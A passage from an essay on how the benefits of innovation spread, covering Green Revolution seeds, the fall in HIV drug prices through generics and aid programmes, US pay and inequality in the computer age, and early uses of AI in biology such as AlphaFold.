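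Pingali blames government policy more than the seeds. Subsidies made water, fertiliser and pesticides so cheap that farmers used too much of them. When Indonesia ended its pesticide subsidies in the early 1990s, insecticide use fell sharply.

Defenders of the Green Revolution also reply that higher yields kept forests and grasslands from being turned into cropland. Baldos and colleagues estimate that the world had 16 million fewer hectares of cropland in 2015 than it would have had without the new seeds. An earlier study estimated the reduction at 18 to 27 million hectares. Sixteen million hectares is only about 1% of the world's cropland, but clearing that land would have released about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases.

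In some places that adopted the high-yielding seeds, farming became more profitable and cropland expanded. Elsewhere, lower crop prices discouraged farmers from clearing land. As a result, much of the land saved is in other countries, far from the people in Punjab who live with the pollution.

### Why the gains spread where they did

Free seeds made fast copying possible, but Africa had access to the same seeds in the 1960s and gained little from them. The seeds worked where breeders had adapted them to local conditions and farmers could get water, fertiliser and credit. Asia had already invested heavily in irrigation, and its governments supported crop prices and subsidised fertiliser. The price supports and subsidies sped up adoption and later added to pollution.

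The researchers' focus on poor farmers' problems also mattered. The United States had one of the strongest farm research systems in the world, but it contributed almost none of the new varieties directly because it bred plants for American conditions. The international centres employed far fewer scientists, but they worked in the countries whose crops they wanted to improve. Free scientific results, including AI's predictions of protein shapes, likewise have to be adapted by somebody with the money and a reason to do it.

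That work also has to continue, because pests and diseases evolve. Pingali cites a review of 292 studies in which the typical return on farm research was 40 to 60% a year. Yet investment in agriculture dropped sharply after the mid-1980s and recovered only in the mid-2000s. During that time, research on resistance to wheat rust largely stopped because people thought the problem was solved. Then a new strain of stem rust, Ug99, attacked the improved wheat.

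## HIV medicines, 1996–2026

HIV is a virus that destroys the immune system. Without treatment, most infected people develop AIDS and die of infections or cancers that a healthy body could fight off. In 1996 doctors began treating HIV with three drugs at once, because the virus mutates fast enough to escape one drug but rarely escapes three. Companies held patents on most of these drugs, unlike the high-yielding wheat and rice, which public research centres had given away.

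The effect in rich countries was immediate. *Declining morbidity and mortality among patients with advanced human immunodeficiency virus infection* (Palella, Delaney and colleagues, 1998) reports on 1,255 very ill patients at nine American clinics, whose death rate fell from 29.4 per 100 patients a year in 1995 to 8.8 by the spring of 1997. Patients with private insurance were more likely to get the strongest drugs than patients on public insurance, and less likely to die. Across the United States, AIDS deaths peaked at 50,628 in 1995 and fell to about 17,000 a year from 1999, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report *HIV surveillance*.

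A year of HIV treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000. Five years after the drugs reached the West, only about 2% of patients in developing countries were taking them, according to *A Dollar A Day*, Tweel's history of AIDS drug prices for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker.

### Why the drugs cost so much

A patent usually keeps rivals out for 20 years from the application, so the company can choose the price that earns it the most. Suppose a drug costs $300 a year to make. Insurers in a rich country would pay $10,000 a year for each of 1,000 patients, and 10,000 patients in a poor country could pay $350. If the company charges everyone $350, it earns $50 on each of 11,000 patients, or $550,000. If it charges everyone $10,000, it earns $9,700 on each of 1,000 patients, or $9.7 million. It will choose the higher price, and 10,000 people will go without a drug they could have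 paid for.

The usual defence of patents is that high prices pay for research. Most drug candidates fail, and testing the rest is expensive. If rivals could sell cheap copies from the first day, companies would have little reason to develop new drugs, just as they had little reason to breed wheat that farmers could replant.

This is a good argument for high prices in rich countries, but a weak one for them in poor countries. The company in the example would earn an extra $500,000 by charging $10,000 in the rich country and $350 in the poor one. Anil Soni, who worked on buying AIDS drugs for poor countries, told Tweel that the drug companies had no sales in Africa and expected none, so selling drugs cheaply there would have reduced their research budgets by almost nothing.

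But companies worried that cheap pills would be resold in rich countries. They also had reason to worry that American patients would ask why they paid thirty times as much. When an Indian company offered cheap AIDS drugs for Africa in 2001, activists in Philadelphia decided to campaign against longer drug patents in the United States.

Public institutions had also made some of the discoveries. Yale University held the patent on stavudine and the US government held the patent on zalcitabine, as Perez-Casas, Mace and colleagues (2001) report in *Accessing ARVs*, a guide to AIDS drug prices. Private companies made and sold both drugs.

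### How the price fell to $350

Brazil avoided most of the delay. Its constitution gives citizens a right to healthcare, and from December 1996 the government provided free HIV treatment. It bought patented drugs, made copies of older ones in Brazil and imported ingredients from India. *Survival benefits of antiretroviral therapy in Brazil* estimates that almost 600,000 Brazilians had started treatment by 2014. Those who started in the first few years could expect to live another 11 years, compared with 2.7 without the drugs.

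Indian companies could supply the ingredients because in the early 1970s India had stopped granting patents on medicines and allowed them only on methods of making medicines. A company that found another method could sell the same drug. One of these companies, Cipla, began copying AIDS drugs in 1992. It could also combine three drugs in one pill without permission from the three companies that held the patents. Patients took this pill twice a day instead of several separate ones, which made it easier to keep up the treatment.

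Selling the copies in Africa was harder. In 1995 the World Trade Organization introduced TRIPS, an agreement that requires members to grant patents much as rich countries do, though developing countries had up to ten years to comply. In 1997 South Africa passed a law that let its health minister import cheaper versions of patented drugs and issue *compulsory licences*, which allow a company to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. Thirty-nine drug companies sued. The US government supported them at first and put South Africa on a trade watch list, but changed its position in 1999 after protests by AIDS activists. The companies dropped the case in April 2001 and paid the South African government's legal costs.

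By then some companies were offering discounts for selected projects. Senegal paid between $1,008 and $1,821 per patient a year. At a meeting in Brussels in September 2000, Cipla's head, Yusuf Hamied, had offered a combination for $800, but he got no large orders. James Love, an American economist and campaigner, persuaded Hamied that only a much lower price would convince governments that they could afford treatment.

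In February 2001 Cipla offered the drugs to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, for $350 per patient a year, and to governments for $600. The same combination cost about $10,400 in the United States, according to MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001). By August the brand-name companies had cut their combined price for developing countries to about $700, and Ranbaxy, a rival Indian company, was offering the drugs for about $290.

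Copies were not always cheaper. Perez-Casas and colleagues found that Merck sold indinavir for $600 a year in the poorest countries, while Cipla charged $876 for its copy. Abbott sold ritonavir for $650, while the Indian company Hetero charged $3,504. Generic manufacturers probably had too few orders for these drugs to lower their costs.

In November 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization adopted the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health, which affirmed that governments could use all the exceptions in TRIPS, including compulsory licences, to protect health. Soni argues that TRIPS had never been the main obstacle, because India and the other countries that mattered did not yet have to follow it. But threats could work even without a legal basis, and the declaration made them less frightening. Cipla, for example, had cancelled a shipment to Ghana after the drug company GlaxoSmithKline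 wrongly told it that the drug was under patent there.

### Who paid for the drugs

Cheap drugs did not reach many patients until others paid for them. In 2002, about 6 million people needed treatment, but only 300,000 were getting it. Most patients in the worst-affected countries could not afford even $350 a year.

That year governments and charities set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. It was willing to buy *generics*, copies sold without the original brand name, but needed to know they were good enough. The World Health Organization (WHO) began checking their quality and in March 2002 published its first list of approved HIV products, which had 41 entries.

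In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, a five-year, $15 billion HIV programme. Bush justified it partly by the fall in the price of treatment from $12,000 to under $300. According to Love, Bush's budget director said that the White House could not have justified the programme when the drugs cost a couple of thousand dollars. PEPFAR first bought brand-name drugs and moved to generics after 2004.

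The Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity, then combined the orders of about a dozen countries. It promised manufacturers large orders and prompt payment, and in return they agreed to charge the low price they expected to reach three years later, when they would be making more of the drugs. The price fell to $140. Some analysts at Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell think competition would have brought prices down anyway, but the initiative probably sped up the fall. A study of purchases from 2002 to 2007 found that its prices were significantly lower than other buyers' for 9 of 13 products.

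| Date | Price for a year of treatment | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | $10,439 | Brand-name companies |
| February 2001 | $350 | Cipla's offer to MSF |
| 2005 | $140 | Combined orders from several countries |
| 2023 | Under $45 | Global Fund order for a newer three-drug pill |

The 2023 price comes from the Global Fund's *Global Fund Agreements Substantially Reduce the Price of First-line HIV Treatment* (2023).

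The number of people on treatment worldwide rose from 7.6 million in 2010 to 16.8 million in 2015 and 32.1 million in 2025, according to *Global HIV statistics* (2026), a fact sheet from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS. About 29 million of the 32.1 million live in developing countries. AIDS killed about 570,000 people in 2025, down from 2.1 million in 2004, the worst year.

About half of the world's people with HIV live in eastern and southern Africa, where 85% of them are now on treatment. The share is 80% in western and central Europe and North America, but 56% in eastern Europe and central Asia and 53% in the Middle East and North Africa. Only 55% of children with HIV are on treatment. Worldwide, almost 9 million people with HIV are untreated.

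### What the delay cost

South Africa has the best evidence on the harm from delayed treatment, because it records about 94% of adult deaths. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, fitted a model of the country's epidemic to those records and estimated that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014. They estimated that it would have prevented 2.20 million if South Africa had followed WHO's treatment guidelines promptly from 2004 and reached most diagnosed patients. By these estimates, the slow rollout led to about 480,000 additional deaths.

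Price explains only part of this delay. Generics were already cheap by 2004, but the government of President Thabo Mbeki, who doubted that HIV causes AIDS, resisted using them. According to an earlier estimate cited in *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans*, that resistance led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. By the same estimate, 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government did not run a timely programme to give pregnant women nevirapine, which its maker was offering free to poorer countries for this purpose. The two death tolls overlap, so we can't add them together.

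Neither estimate covers the other poor countries that had no affordable treatment between 1996 and 2001. As a rough guide to the scale, AIDS killed about 1.5 million more people in 2004, the peak year, than in 2025, although more people have the virus now. Not all of those deaths were avoidable, because many countries lacked the clinics and staff to treat everyone, and new infections have also fallen. But if earlier access could have prevented even a third of them, each year of delay at the peak led to about half a million deaths.

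### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, made by Gilead Sciences, is an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months. In PURPOSE 1, a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who took an older daily pill. Many people struggle to take a pill every day or fear that a partner or relative will find the bottle, so two injections a year could protect people for whom pills have not worked.

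Gilead charges about $28,000 a year for lenacapavir in the United States. Generic makers plan to sell it for about $40 in 120 low- and middle-income countries from 2027, as Radar Africa reports in *Landmark deal slashes lenacapavir price to $40 for 120 countries*. In 2024 Gilead gave six generic makers royalty-free licences to produce it. Gilead's chief executive, Daniel O'Day, says the company did this within two weeks of receiving the trial results, as Health Policy Watch reports in *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*.

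US regulators approved the first generic lenacapavir, made by the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, 16 months after approving Gilead's version for prevention (Unitaid, *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention*, 2026). Generic makers can sell it abroad while Gilead's patents keep it out of the American market. The first generic shipment arrived in Zambia in November 2026, a year after Gilead's product did (Global Fund, *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026).

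Gilead's licences left out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although it had tested the drug in all four. Latin America had about 140,000 new infections in 2025, roughly one in nine of the world's total. Governments left out of the licences have to negotiate a price with Gilead or issue a compulsory licence. Brazil was among the first developing countries to treat everyone with HIV, but its income now makes it less likely to be included in licences, because companies expect to earn money there.

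Even in the countries with licences, few people have received the injection. By October 2026 it had reached 175,000 people in nine African countries, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). About 1.2 million people caught HIV in 2025.

Money seems to be a tighter limit than factory capacity. According to AVAC (2026), a group that campaigns for HIV prevention, Gilead says it can make enough of the drug over three years to supply 7.5 million people for one year each, but the Global Fund and PEPFAR have committed to buying only 3 million yearly courses. The Global Fund pays Gilead about $100 per person a year. Three million courses would cost about $300 million at that price and $120 million at the generic price of $40, so a fixed budget could buy two and a half times as many courses with generics.

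Make Medicines Affordable warns in *Lenacapavir* (2026) that a lack of generic tablets could still delay the generic injections, because people starting lenacapavir take tablets on the first two days as well as the injection.

Aid is shrinking just as the drug gets cheaper. International funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, the largest drop in almost two decades. The US government froze foreign aid in January 2025 and later dismantled USAID, its main aid agency. It now wants five-year agreements in which poorer countries gradually take over the cost of routine care (Smart, *After US aid upheaval, State Department lays out a new global health*, 2026). A report covered by ABC News in July 2026 found that the disruption had forced organisations to close clinics and dismiss staff (*US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV*, 2026).

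So far the cuts have slowed progress without reversing it. About 1 million more people were on treatment in 2025 than in 2024, compared with an average increase of almost 2 million a year between 2010 and 2020. Some slowing was likely anyway, because the people still without treatment are harder to reach. Poorer countries raised their own HIV spending by 4%, and they now pay about 60% of the total.

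At $45 per person a year, drugs for 29 million people now cost about $1.3 billion, or 7% of the $17.6 billion available for HIV in low- and middle-income countries in 2025. Most of the rest pays for testing, clinics, staff and prevention, which would still need funding if the drugs were free.

### Cures found with AI

AI could shorten the search for a drug and perhaps some of the testing, but most of the delay for poor patients with HIV came after scientists had found the treatment. Amodei guesses that half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, which would be much faster than HIV treatment spread. In 2015, nineteen years after combination therapy arrived, 47% of people with HIV were taking it. The comparison is a little unfair, because WHO did not recommend treatment for everyone with the virus until that year.

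Lenacapavir shows that the wait can be much shorter. Gilead licensed the drug before regulators approved it for prevention, and the Global Fund, PEPFAR and experienced generic makers already existed. Companies could also license drugs designed with AI early, and it would cost them little in countries where they expect few sales.

Efforts to treat HIV had unusual advantages, though. The disease was infectious and killed millions of young adults, which frightened rich governments, and a large activist movement kept up the pressure. Alzheimer's disease and most cancers have no equivalent of the Global Fund. Many new treatments for them are also antibodies or altered cells, which are much harder to copy than pills. Middle-income countries could fare worst, since they may be too rich to qualify for cheap licences and their patients may be unable to afford American prices.

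Copying new drugs as Cipla did has also become harder. India has granted patents on medicines since 2005, so an Indian company usually needs the patent owner's permission or a compulsory licence to make a copy. For most future cures, the patent owner will decide when poor countries get a cheap version, unless their governments are willing to override the patent.

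## Computers, pay and prices in the United States since 1980

Computers became cheap without a campaign, whereas HIV patients in poor countries waited years for affordable copies of the drugs. IBM began selling its first personal computer in 1981, and other companies soon made compatible machines. The US Census Bureau found that 8% of American homes had a computer in 1984 and 51% had one in 2000. Employers used computers for much of the filing, typing, bookkeeping and machine operation that people had done.

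Buyers clearly gained from cheap computers. It is harder to tell whether workers gained, because ordinary workers' pay fell behind output at about the time computers began to spread.

### Pay and output before and after 1979

The table shows the growth of output per hour and of pay, both adjusted for prices. The figures are from the index in *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning American think tank. Pay includes benefits such as health insurance and covers workers who do not supervise others, about 80% of the private workforce.

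| Period | Output per hour | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1948 to late 1979 | +117% | +91% |
| Late 1979 to early 2026 | +93% | +34% |

Pay on this index was no higher in the summer of 1998 than at the end of 1978, although output per hour had risen by about a fifth. That stagnation resembles the early decades of Engels' pause.

Figures for the median worker, who earns more than half of all workers and less than the other half, begin only in 1973. Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, found that median pay rose by 11% between 1973 and 2016, while output per hour rose by 75%. As in Britain, part of the gap arose because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what American businesses produced.

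People at the top did much better. In *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998*, Piketty and Saez (2003) used tax returns to estimate the share of income going to the richest 1%. In their series, which leaves out profits from selling shares and property, that share fell from about 11% in 1948 to about 8% in 1979, then rose to 17.6% by 2019.

EPI blames policy, arguing that from the late 1970s the government tolerated more unemployment to hold down inflation, raised the minimum wage less often, let employers resist unions and cut taxes on high incomes. Computers arrived in the same years as these changes, so we cannot separate the effects of technology from those of policy by timing alone.

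### How much of the gain innovators keep

The most optimistic estimate of who benefits from new technology is in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society, and that the rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices.

Nordhaus studied how much of the savings from better technology American businesses outside farming kept from 1948 to 2001. Profits rise with productivity if companies keep the savings, and prices fall with costs if competition forces companies to pass them on. By comparing productivity with prices and profits, he estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the savings. He judged that they then lose about a fifth of that extra profit each year, as patents expire and rivals catch up.

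Suppose an invention saves $100 a year forever, and the inventor's company keeps $7 of that in the first year and 20% less each year after that. Economists use an interest rate to count later gains for less. At a rate of 9%, all the savings are worth about $1,211 today and the company's part about $26, or 2.2%. At a lower rate the company's share would be smaller, because buyers' gains come later than the company's.

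The estimate has several weaknesses. It treats all productivity growth as the result of innovation, including growth from publicly funded research that nobody tried to profit from. It is also an average, and a few companies keep far more than 2.2%. The data end in 2001, before Google and Apple became some of the most profitable companies in history.

Nordhaus also counts the savings as lasting forever, but someone else would often have made the same invention a few years later. If a rival would have invented the $100 machine five years later, the company contributed only five years of savings, worth about $424. Its $26 is then 6% of that, nearly three times its share if the savings are counted forever.

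Even if shareholders receive exactly 2.2% of an innovation's value, inequality could still increase a lot. If an innovation is worth $100 billion and 1,000 shareholders own the company behind it, they receive an average of $2.2 million each. The other $97.8 billion comes to about $290 for each American.

The figure also doesn't show how the 98% is divided. In the mid-2000s to mid-2010s, yearly spending averaged about $91,000 in the richest fifth of American households and $21,000 in the poorest, so if innovation lowered every price by 1%, the richest fifth would save more than four times as much in dollars. The savings also include wages that companies no longer pay. In the hypothetical drug factory, some of the money patients saved was income that the dismissed workers lost.

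Nordhaus's figure is therefore good evidence that innovators rarely keep most of the value they create, but it does little to show that the rest reaches the people who need it most.

### New products for richer buyers

A 1% price cut for everybody would help rich and poor households in proportion to their spending. In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, Jaravel (2018) found that price changes in American shops differed between rich and poor households.

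Jaravel used records from about 50,000 households that scanned the barcode of everything they bought between 2004 and 2015. For products on sale in consecutive years, prices rose by 1.87% a year for the poorest fifth of households and by 1.21% for the richest fifth. Over eleven years, those rates add up to increases of 23% and 14%. When he also counted the benefit of having more products to choose from, the yearly gap widened from about 0.66 to 0.88 percentage points.

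Many new products never spread from rich buyers to poor ones, because rich and poor households buy different things. Cars followed the more hopeful path usually described for new products, starting as luxuries for the rich and then becoming cheap. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described the same path when he wrote that capitalism's achievement was to bring silk stockings within reach of factory girls as well as queens.

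In Jaravel's explanation, companies prefer markets with room for extra sales because developing a new product costs roughly the same whether it sells a thousand units or a million. A market of constant size, even a large one, has usually attracted about as many products as it can support. When a market grows, new products can enter and still cover their costs, and the competition forces makers of existing products to accept lower profit margins. Since the 1980s the number and incomes of well-off households have grown quickly, so companies have launched more products for them.

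Organic food is an example of this process. Sales grew by about 11% a year between 2004 and 2015, compared with 3% for food as a whole. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and only 7% more in 2015. Cheaper organic food also held down the official index of food prices, which the government uses to set the value of food stamps, its food aid for poor families. Most families on food stamps didn't buy organic food, but their aid rose more slowly because of it.

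Prices might also have fallen first and attracted buyers afterwards. To rule this out, Jaravel used changes in population that had nothing to do with prices. If older people buy more of a certain soup, for example, demand for it will rise as their number grows. He found that when demand for a product grew one percentage point faster, the price of existing versions rose about 0.4 points more slowly. He calculates that this effect explains about half of the gap in inflation between rich and poor.

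The barcode data cover only about 7 to 13% of household spending, mostly groceries and household goods, and few of those products involve important new technology. Jaravel therefore also matched official price data to everything households buy. The inflation gap was smaller, at about 0.35 percentage points a year, but prices still rose more slowly for the rich. Over eleven years, the cost of living rose by 27% for the poorest fifth of households and 22% for the richest fifth.

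These results are consistent with Nordhaus, since buyers can get nearly all of the gain through lower prices while richer buyers get more than their share of it. Companies that develop AI products have the same reason to aim at growing markets with well-paid customers, unless everybody uses the product.

### Education and the demand for skill

Cheaper goods help a household little if its pay falls. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explain American wages as a contest between technology, which raises the demand for educated workers because they can use it, and education, which raises the supply. Graduates' pay advantage shrinks when supply grows faster than demand and widens when it grows more slowly.

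For most of the 20th century, the supply of educated workers grew faster than the demand for them. Americans born around 1950 had about six more years of schooling than those born in the 1870s, but those born around 1975 had less than one year more than the 1950 group. Technology kept increasing the demand for graduates at much the same pace, so their pay rose relative to everybody else's. College graduates earned about 1.5 times as much as high-school graduates in 1980 and about 1.8 times as much in 2005.

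Their model fits in one line:

yearly growth in the graduate pay advantage = (growth in relative demand for graduates − growth in relative supply) ÷ 1.64.

The number 1.64 measures how easily employers can replace graduates with other workers. The supply of graduates relative to other workers grew by about 3.8% a year between 1960 and 1980 and by about 2% a year between 1980 and 2005. If demand grew by 3.3% a year in the later period, graduates' pay advantage should have grown by about 0.8% a year, which matches the actual growth. If supply had kept growing at 3.8% a year, the advantage would have shrunk by about 0.3% a year.

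This account is encouraging because it implies that more education would spread the gains. But it can't explain why men without a high-school diploma earned less in real terms in the 2010s than in 1980. In the model, technology that makes graduates more productive also raises the pay of people who work with them. The model also doesn't explain why the richest 1% pulled away from other graduates.

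### Automation of tasks

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer an explanation of how technology can lower wages. They divide work into tasks, such as welding a joint, checking an invoice or persuading a customer. When automation moves a task from people to machines, the workers who used to do it must compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers their pay.

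Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and country of birth. They estimated the share of each group's work that machines had taken over, based on how far workers' share of income had fallen in the group's industries and how much routine work, such as assembly or record-keeping, the group did there. They used workers' share of income because machines that replace workers shift income towards owners. Groups that lost the most tasks had the slowest wage growth between 1980 and 2016. This relationship accounts for 50 to 70% of the differences in wage growth between the groups.

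A falling labour share can have other causes, including weaker unions and companies with more power to raise prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo still found the relationship after allowing for these. They also got similar results when they measured automation by the spread of robots, specialised software and automated machinery. Their figure covers only pay differences between groups, so it doesn't explain why two people of the same age and education came to earn such different amounts.

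They estimate that automation cut the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8% and those of similar women by 2.3%, while adding only modestly to productivity. When machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, workers bear the losses and get few of the gains. Suppose a shop pays a cashier $20 an hour and can install a self-checkout machine that does the same work for $19. The cashier loses the job, but the shop saves only 5% on that work, so its prices barely fall. A machine that did the work for $2 would also replace the cashier, but customers would save far more and spend the money elsewhere, which would create jobs.

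Education and automation probably both affected pay. Many of the groups that lost tasks to automation were also the least educated, so the two explanations overlap. But they imply different remedies. If automation is the cause, a college degree helps only if graduates' tasks are harder to automate than other workers' tasks. Graduates' tasks were mostly harder to automate with computers that followed fixed rules, but AI can also write, program and analyse.

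### Who shares a patent's profits

Workers can also gain if a company shares its profits with them. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) linked American patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 to companies' and workers' tax records to measure how much workers receive.

Researchers compared companies whose first patent application was initially accepted with similar companies whose first application was initially rejected. The two groups had been growing at the same pace before the decision, so later differences probably came from the patent. Most patents made no measurable difference. But among the fifth of applications likely to be most valuable, initial acceptance raised combined wages and profits by about $12,400 per worker a year. Wages accounted for about $3,700 of that, so workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar and owners kept the rest,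 before interest and tax.

Employees who were at the company when it applied for the patent gained about $7,800 a year, or 11%. The gains went mainly to the better-paid half of them, and men gained more than women. Company officers and inventors had especially large gains. The companies took on more staff after a patent, but the pay of new hires didn't change.

Kline and colleagues attribute this to how hard experienced workers are to replace. Replacing one costs these companies about as much as a new hire earns in a year, so they pay experienced workers more to keep them, while new hires get the going rate.

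Half of the companies had 17 employees or fewer when they first applied for a patent. Large companies may share less of a patent's profits with their workers, because many of those workers do standard jobs that others can learn quickly. Large companies can also buy cleaning, catering and customer service from outside firms, whose staff have no claim on the profits.

### Does faster growth still raise pay?

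Faster technical progress may still help the typical worker, even if workers lose tasks to machines and new hires get nothing from patents. Stansbury and Summers argue that productivity growth can raise typical pay even while pay falls behind productivity, if something else is holding pay down.

They tested this by comparing years of fast and slow productivity growth:

growth in pay = a constant + β × growth in output per hour.

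β is the number of percentage points that each extra point of productivity growth adds to pay growth, so a β of 0 would mean the link has broken. Since 1973, the estimated β is between 0.7 and 1 for the median worker, and between 0.4 and 0.7 for the average worker who does not supervise others. The constant represents whatever held pay down regardless of productivity.

These estimates imply that an extra percentage point of productivity growth every year for 40 years would leave median pay about a third to a half higher than otherwise. That would be a large gain even if inequality kept rising, and the estimates are the best American evidence that faster progress helps ordinary workers.

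EPI's own index gives some support to the idea that pay grows faster when output per hour does. Between late 1979 and late 1995, output per hour grew by 18% and pay fell by 2%. Over the next ten years, when companies were putting the internet and cheap computers to use, output per hour grew by 23% and pay by 11%. The period from late 2005 to late 2019 fits less well, since output per hour grew by only 18% over fourteen years and pay still grew by 15%.

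Unemployment was very low in the late 1990s, which complicates the comparison because low unemployment gives workers more power to ask for a raise, whatever happens to productivity. Stansbury and Summers allowed for unemployment, but EPI replied that small changes in how they did so substantially weaken some of their results. The link between productivity and pay probably still exists, but its strength is less certain than Stansbury and Summers' range suggests.

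Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology caused the gap between pay and output. They reasoned that if it did, the gap should widen fastest when productivity grows fastest. They found no sign of this in the gap between average and median pay, and little sign of it in the labour share except after 2000. They conclude that technology alone is unlikely to be the cause.

That test works only if important new technology raises productivity a great deal, but a self-checkout machine that is barely cheaper than a cashier lowers pay without raising productivity much. The results of Stansbury and Summers are therefore compatible with those of Acemoglu and Restrepo. Technology tends to raise pay when it greatly raises output, but may not when it merely replaces workers.

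### How much inequality rose after taxes

The fourth route, taxes and public spending, can offset some of the harm done by the others. Economists disagree sharply about how much it has done so, because tax returns cover only about 60% of national income and researchers have to decide who received the rest.

*Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) found a much smaller rise in inequality than Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found in 2018. Auten worked at the US Treasury, and Splinter works for the tax committee of Congress. The table shows estimates of the richest 1%'s share of income, including those compared in *Measuring Income Inequality* (Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe).

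| Estimate | Years | Change in the top 1%'s share |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax, Auten and Splinter | 1979–2019 | 9% to 14% |
| Before tax, Congressional Budget Office | 1979–2019 | 9% to 16% |
| After tax and transfers, Auten and Splinter | 1960–2019 | 8% to 9% |
| After tax and transfers, Piketty, Saez and Zucman | 1960–2019 | 9% to 15% |

The two teams differ just as much about the poorer half of the country. Piketty, Saez and Zucman found that its average income before tax hardly changed in real terms between 1979 and 2019. Auten and Splinter found that it grew by more than a third, and by two-thirds after taxes and government payments.

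Some of Auten and Splinter's corrections are hard to dispute. A 1986 tax reform encouraged business owners to move profits from their companies' tax returns to their own, which made the rich suddenly appear richer. Marriage also declined much more among people on low and middle incomes than among the rich. Couples who would once have filed one return now filed two, which increased the total number of returns, so the top 1% of returns covered more people.

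The main disagreement is over untaxed business income. Partnerships, which include many law firms, property companies and oil businesses, can deduct the cost of buildings and equipment from their profits faster than these wear out, so their real income is much higher than their taxable income. In their reply to Auten and Splinter, *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) examined the pair's computer code and found that it assigned about $343 billion of this untaxed income for 2019 to self-employed people, such as farmers and Uber drivers, instead of to the partners. The top 1% receive about 80% of taxable partnership income but only 15% of the taxable income of the self-employed.

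Piketty and colleagues estimate that this mistake and a similar one about another type of company lower the top 1%'s share by almost two percentage points in 2019 but hardly at all in 1980. Correcting these mistakes alone would increase the rise in the pre-tax share that Auten and Splinter find from 4.4 points to more than 6, close to the 7 points that the Congressional Budget Office found. Piketty and colleagues also object to how Auten and Splinter divide up tax evasion and untaxed income from savings. When Piketty and colleagues change these assumptions too, they get results close to their own.

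In the September 2024 version of their reply, Piketty and colleagues changed the word "error" to "empirical issue". Auten and Splinter had defended their work in December 2023, writing that other reasonable assumptions change the top 1%'s share very little. Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) quotes their response. It predates the July 2024 reply, so it doesn't settle the question of the partnerships.

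Piketty and colleagues have the stronger argument about partnerships, because a business's income should be attributed to its owners. Auten and Splinter are probably right that figures from tax returns alone exaggerate the rise in inequality. The Congressional Budget Office's pre-tax figures fall between those of the two groups, and Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* points out that the office's figures still show a significant rise in the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and transfers.

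Even Auten and Splinter's optimistic result depends heavily on government. They find that the top 1%'s share of income rose by 4.4 percentage points before taxes and transfers between 1979 and 2019, but by only 1.4 points after them. Government payments to households, including pensions and health insurance, grew from 5% of national income in 1960 to 16% in 2019. If they are right that the poorer half of Americans became much better off in the computer age, a large part of the reason is that Congress taxed and spent more to help that half.

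## AI in biology and medicine so far

Office and factory computers mostly took over work that people could write rules for. Since about 2020, scientists have also used AI on problems that nobody could write rules for, and some of the best-documented results are in biology and medicine. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is free to researchers almost everywhere. Rentosertib, a lung drug that a company found with AI, probably won't reach patients before 2030. In Sweden, software that reads breast scans has already helped radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed.

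### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI program made by Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured and published over several decades, mostly with public money. The program also compares each protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein.

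DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a publicly funded research centre, put AlphaFold's predictions in a free database. By 2023 it covered more than 214 million proteins (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*). *AI is transforming science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026) reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, over a third of them in low- and middle-income countries. Scientists in Malaysia have used it to study melioidosis, a tropical infection deadlier than dengue, and scientists in India to breed soybeans that resist a root disease.

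James Manyika is a senior executive at Google and Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind, so both have reason to choose flattering figures. Their figures are counts of researchers, and nobody has a comparable count of patients. Google DeepMind (2025) estimates that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research concerns disease, but most of that research is still far from a treatment.

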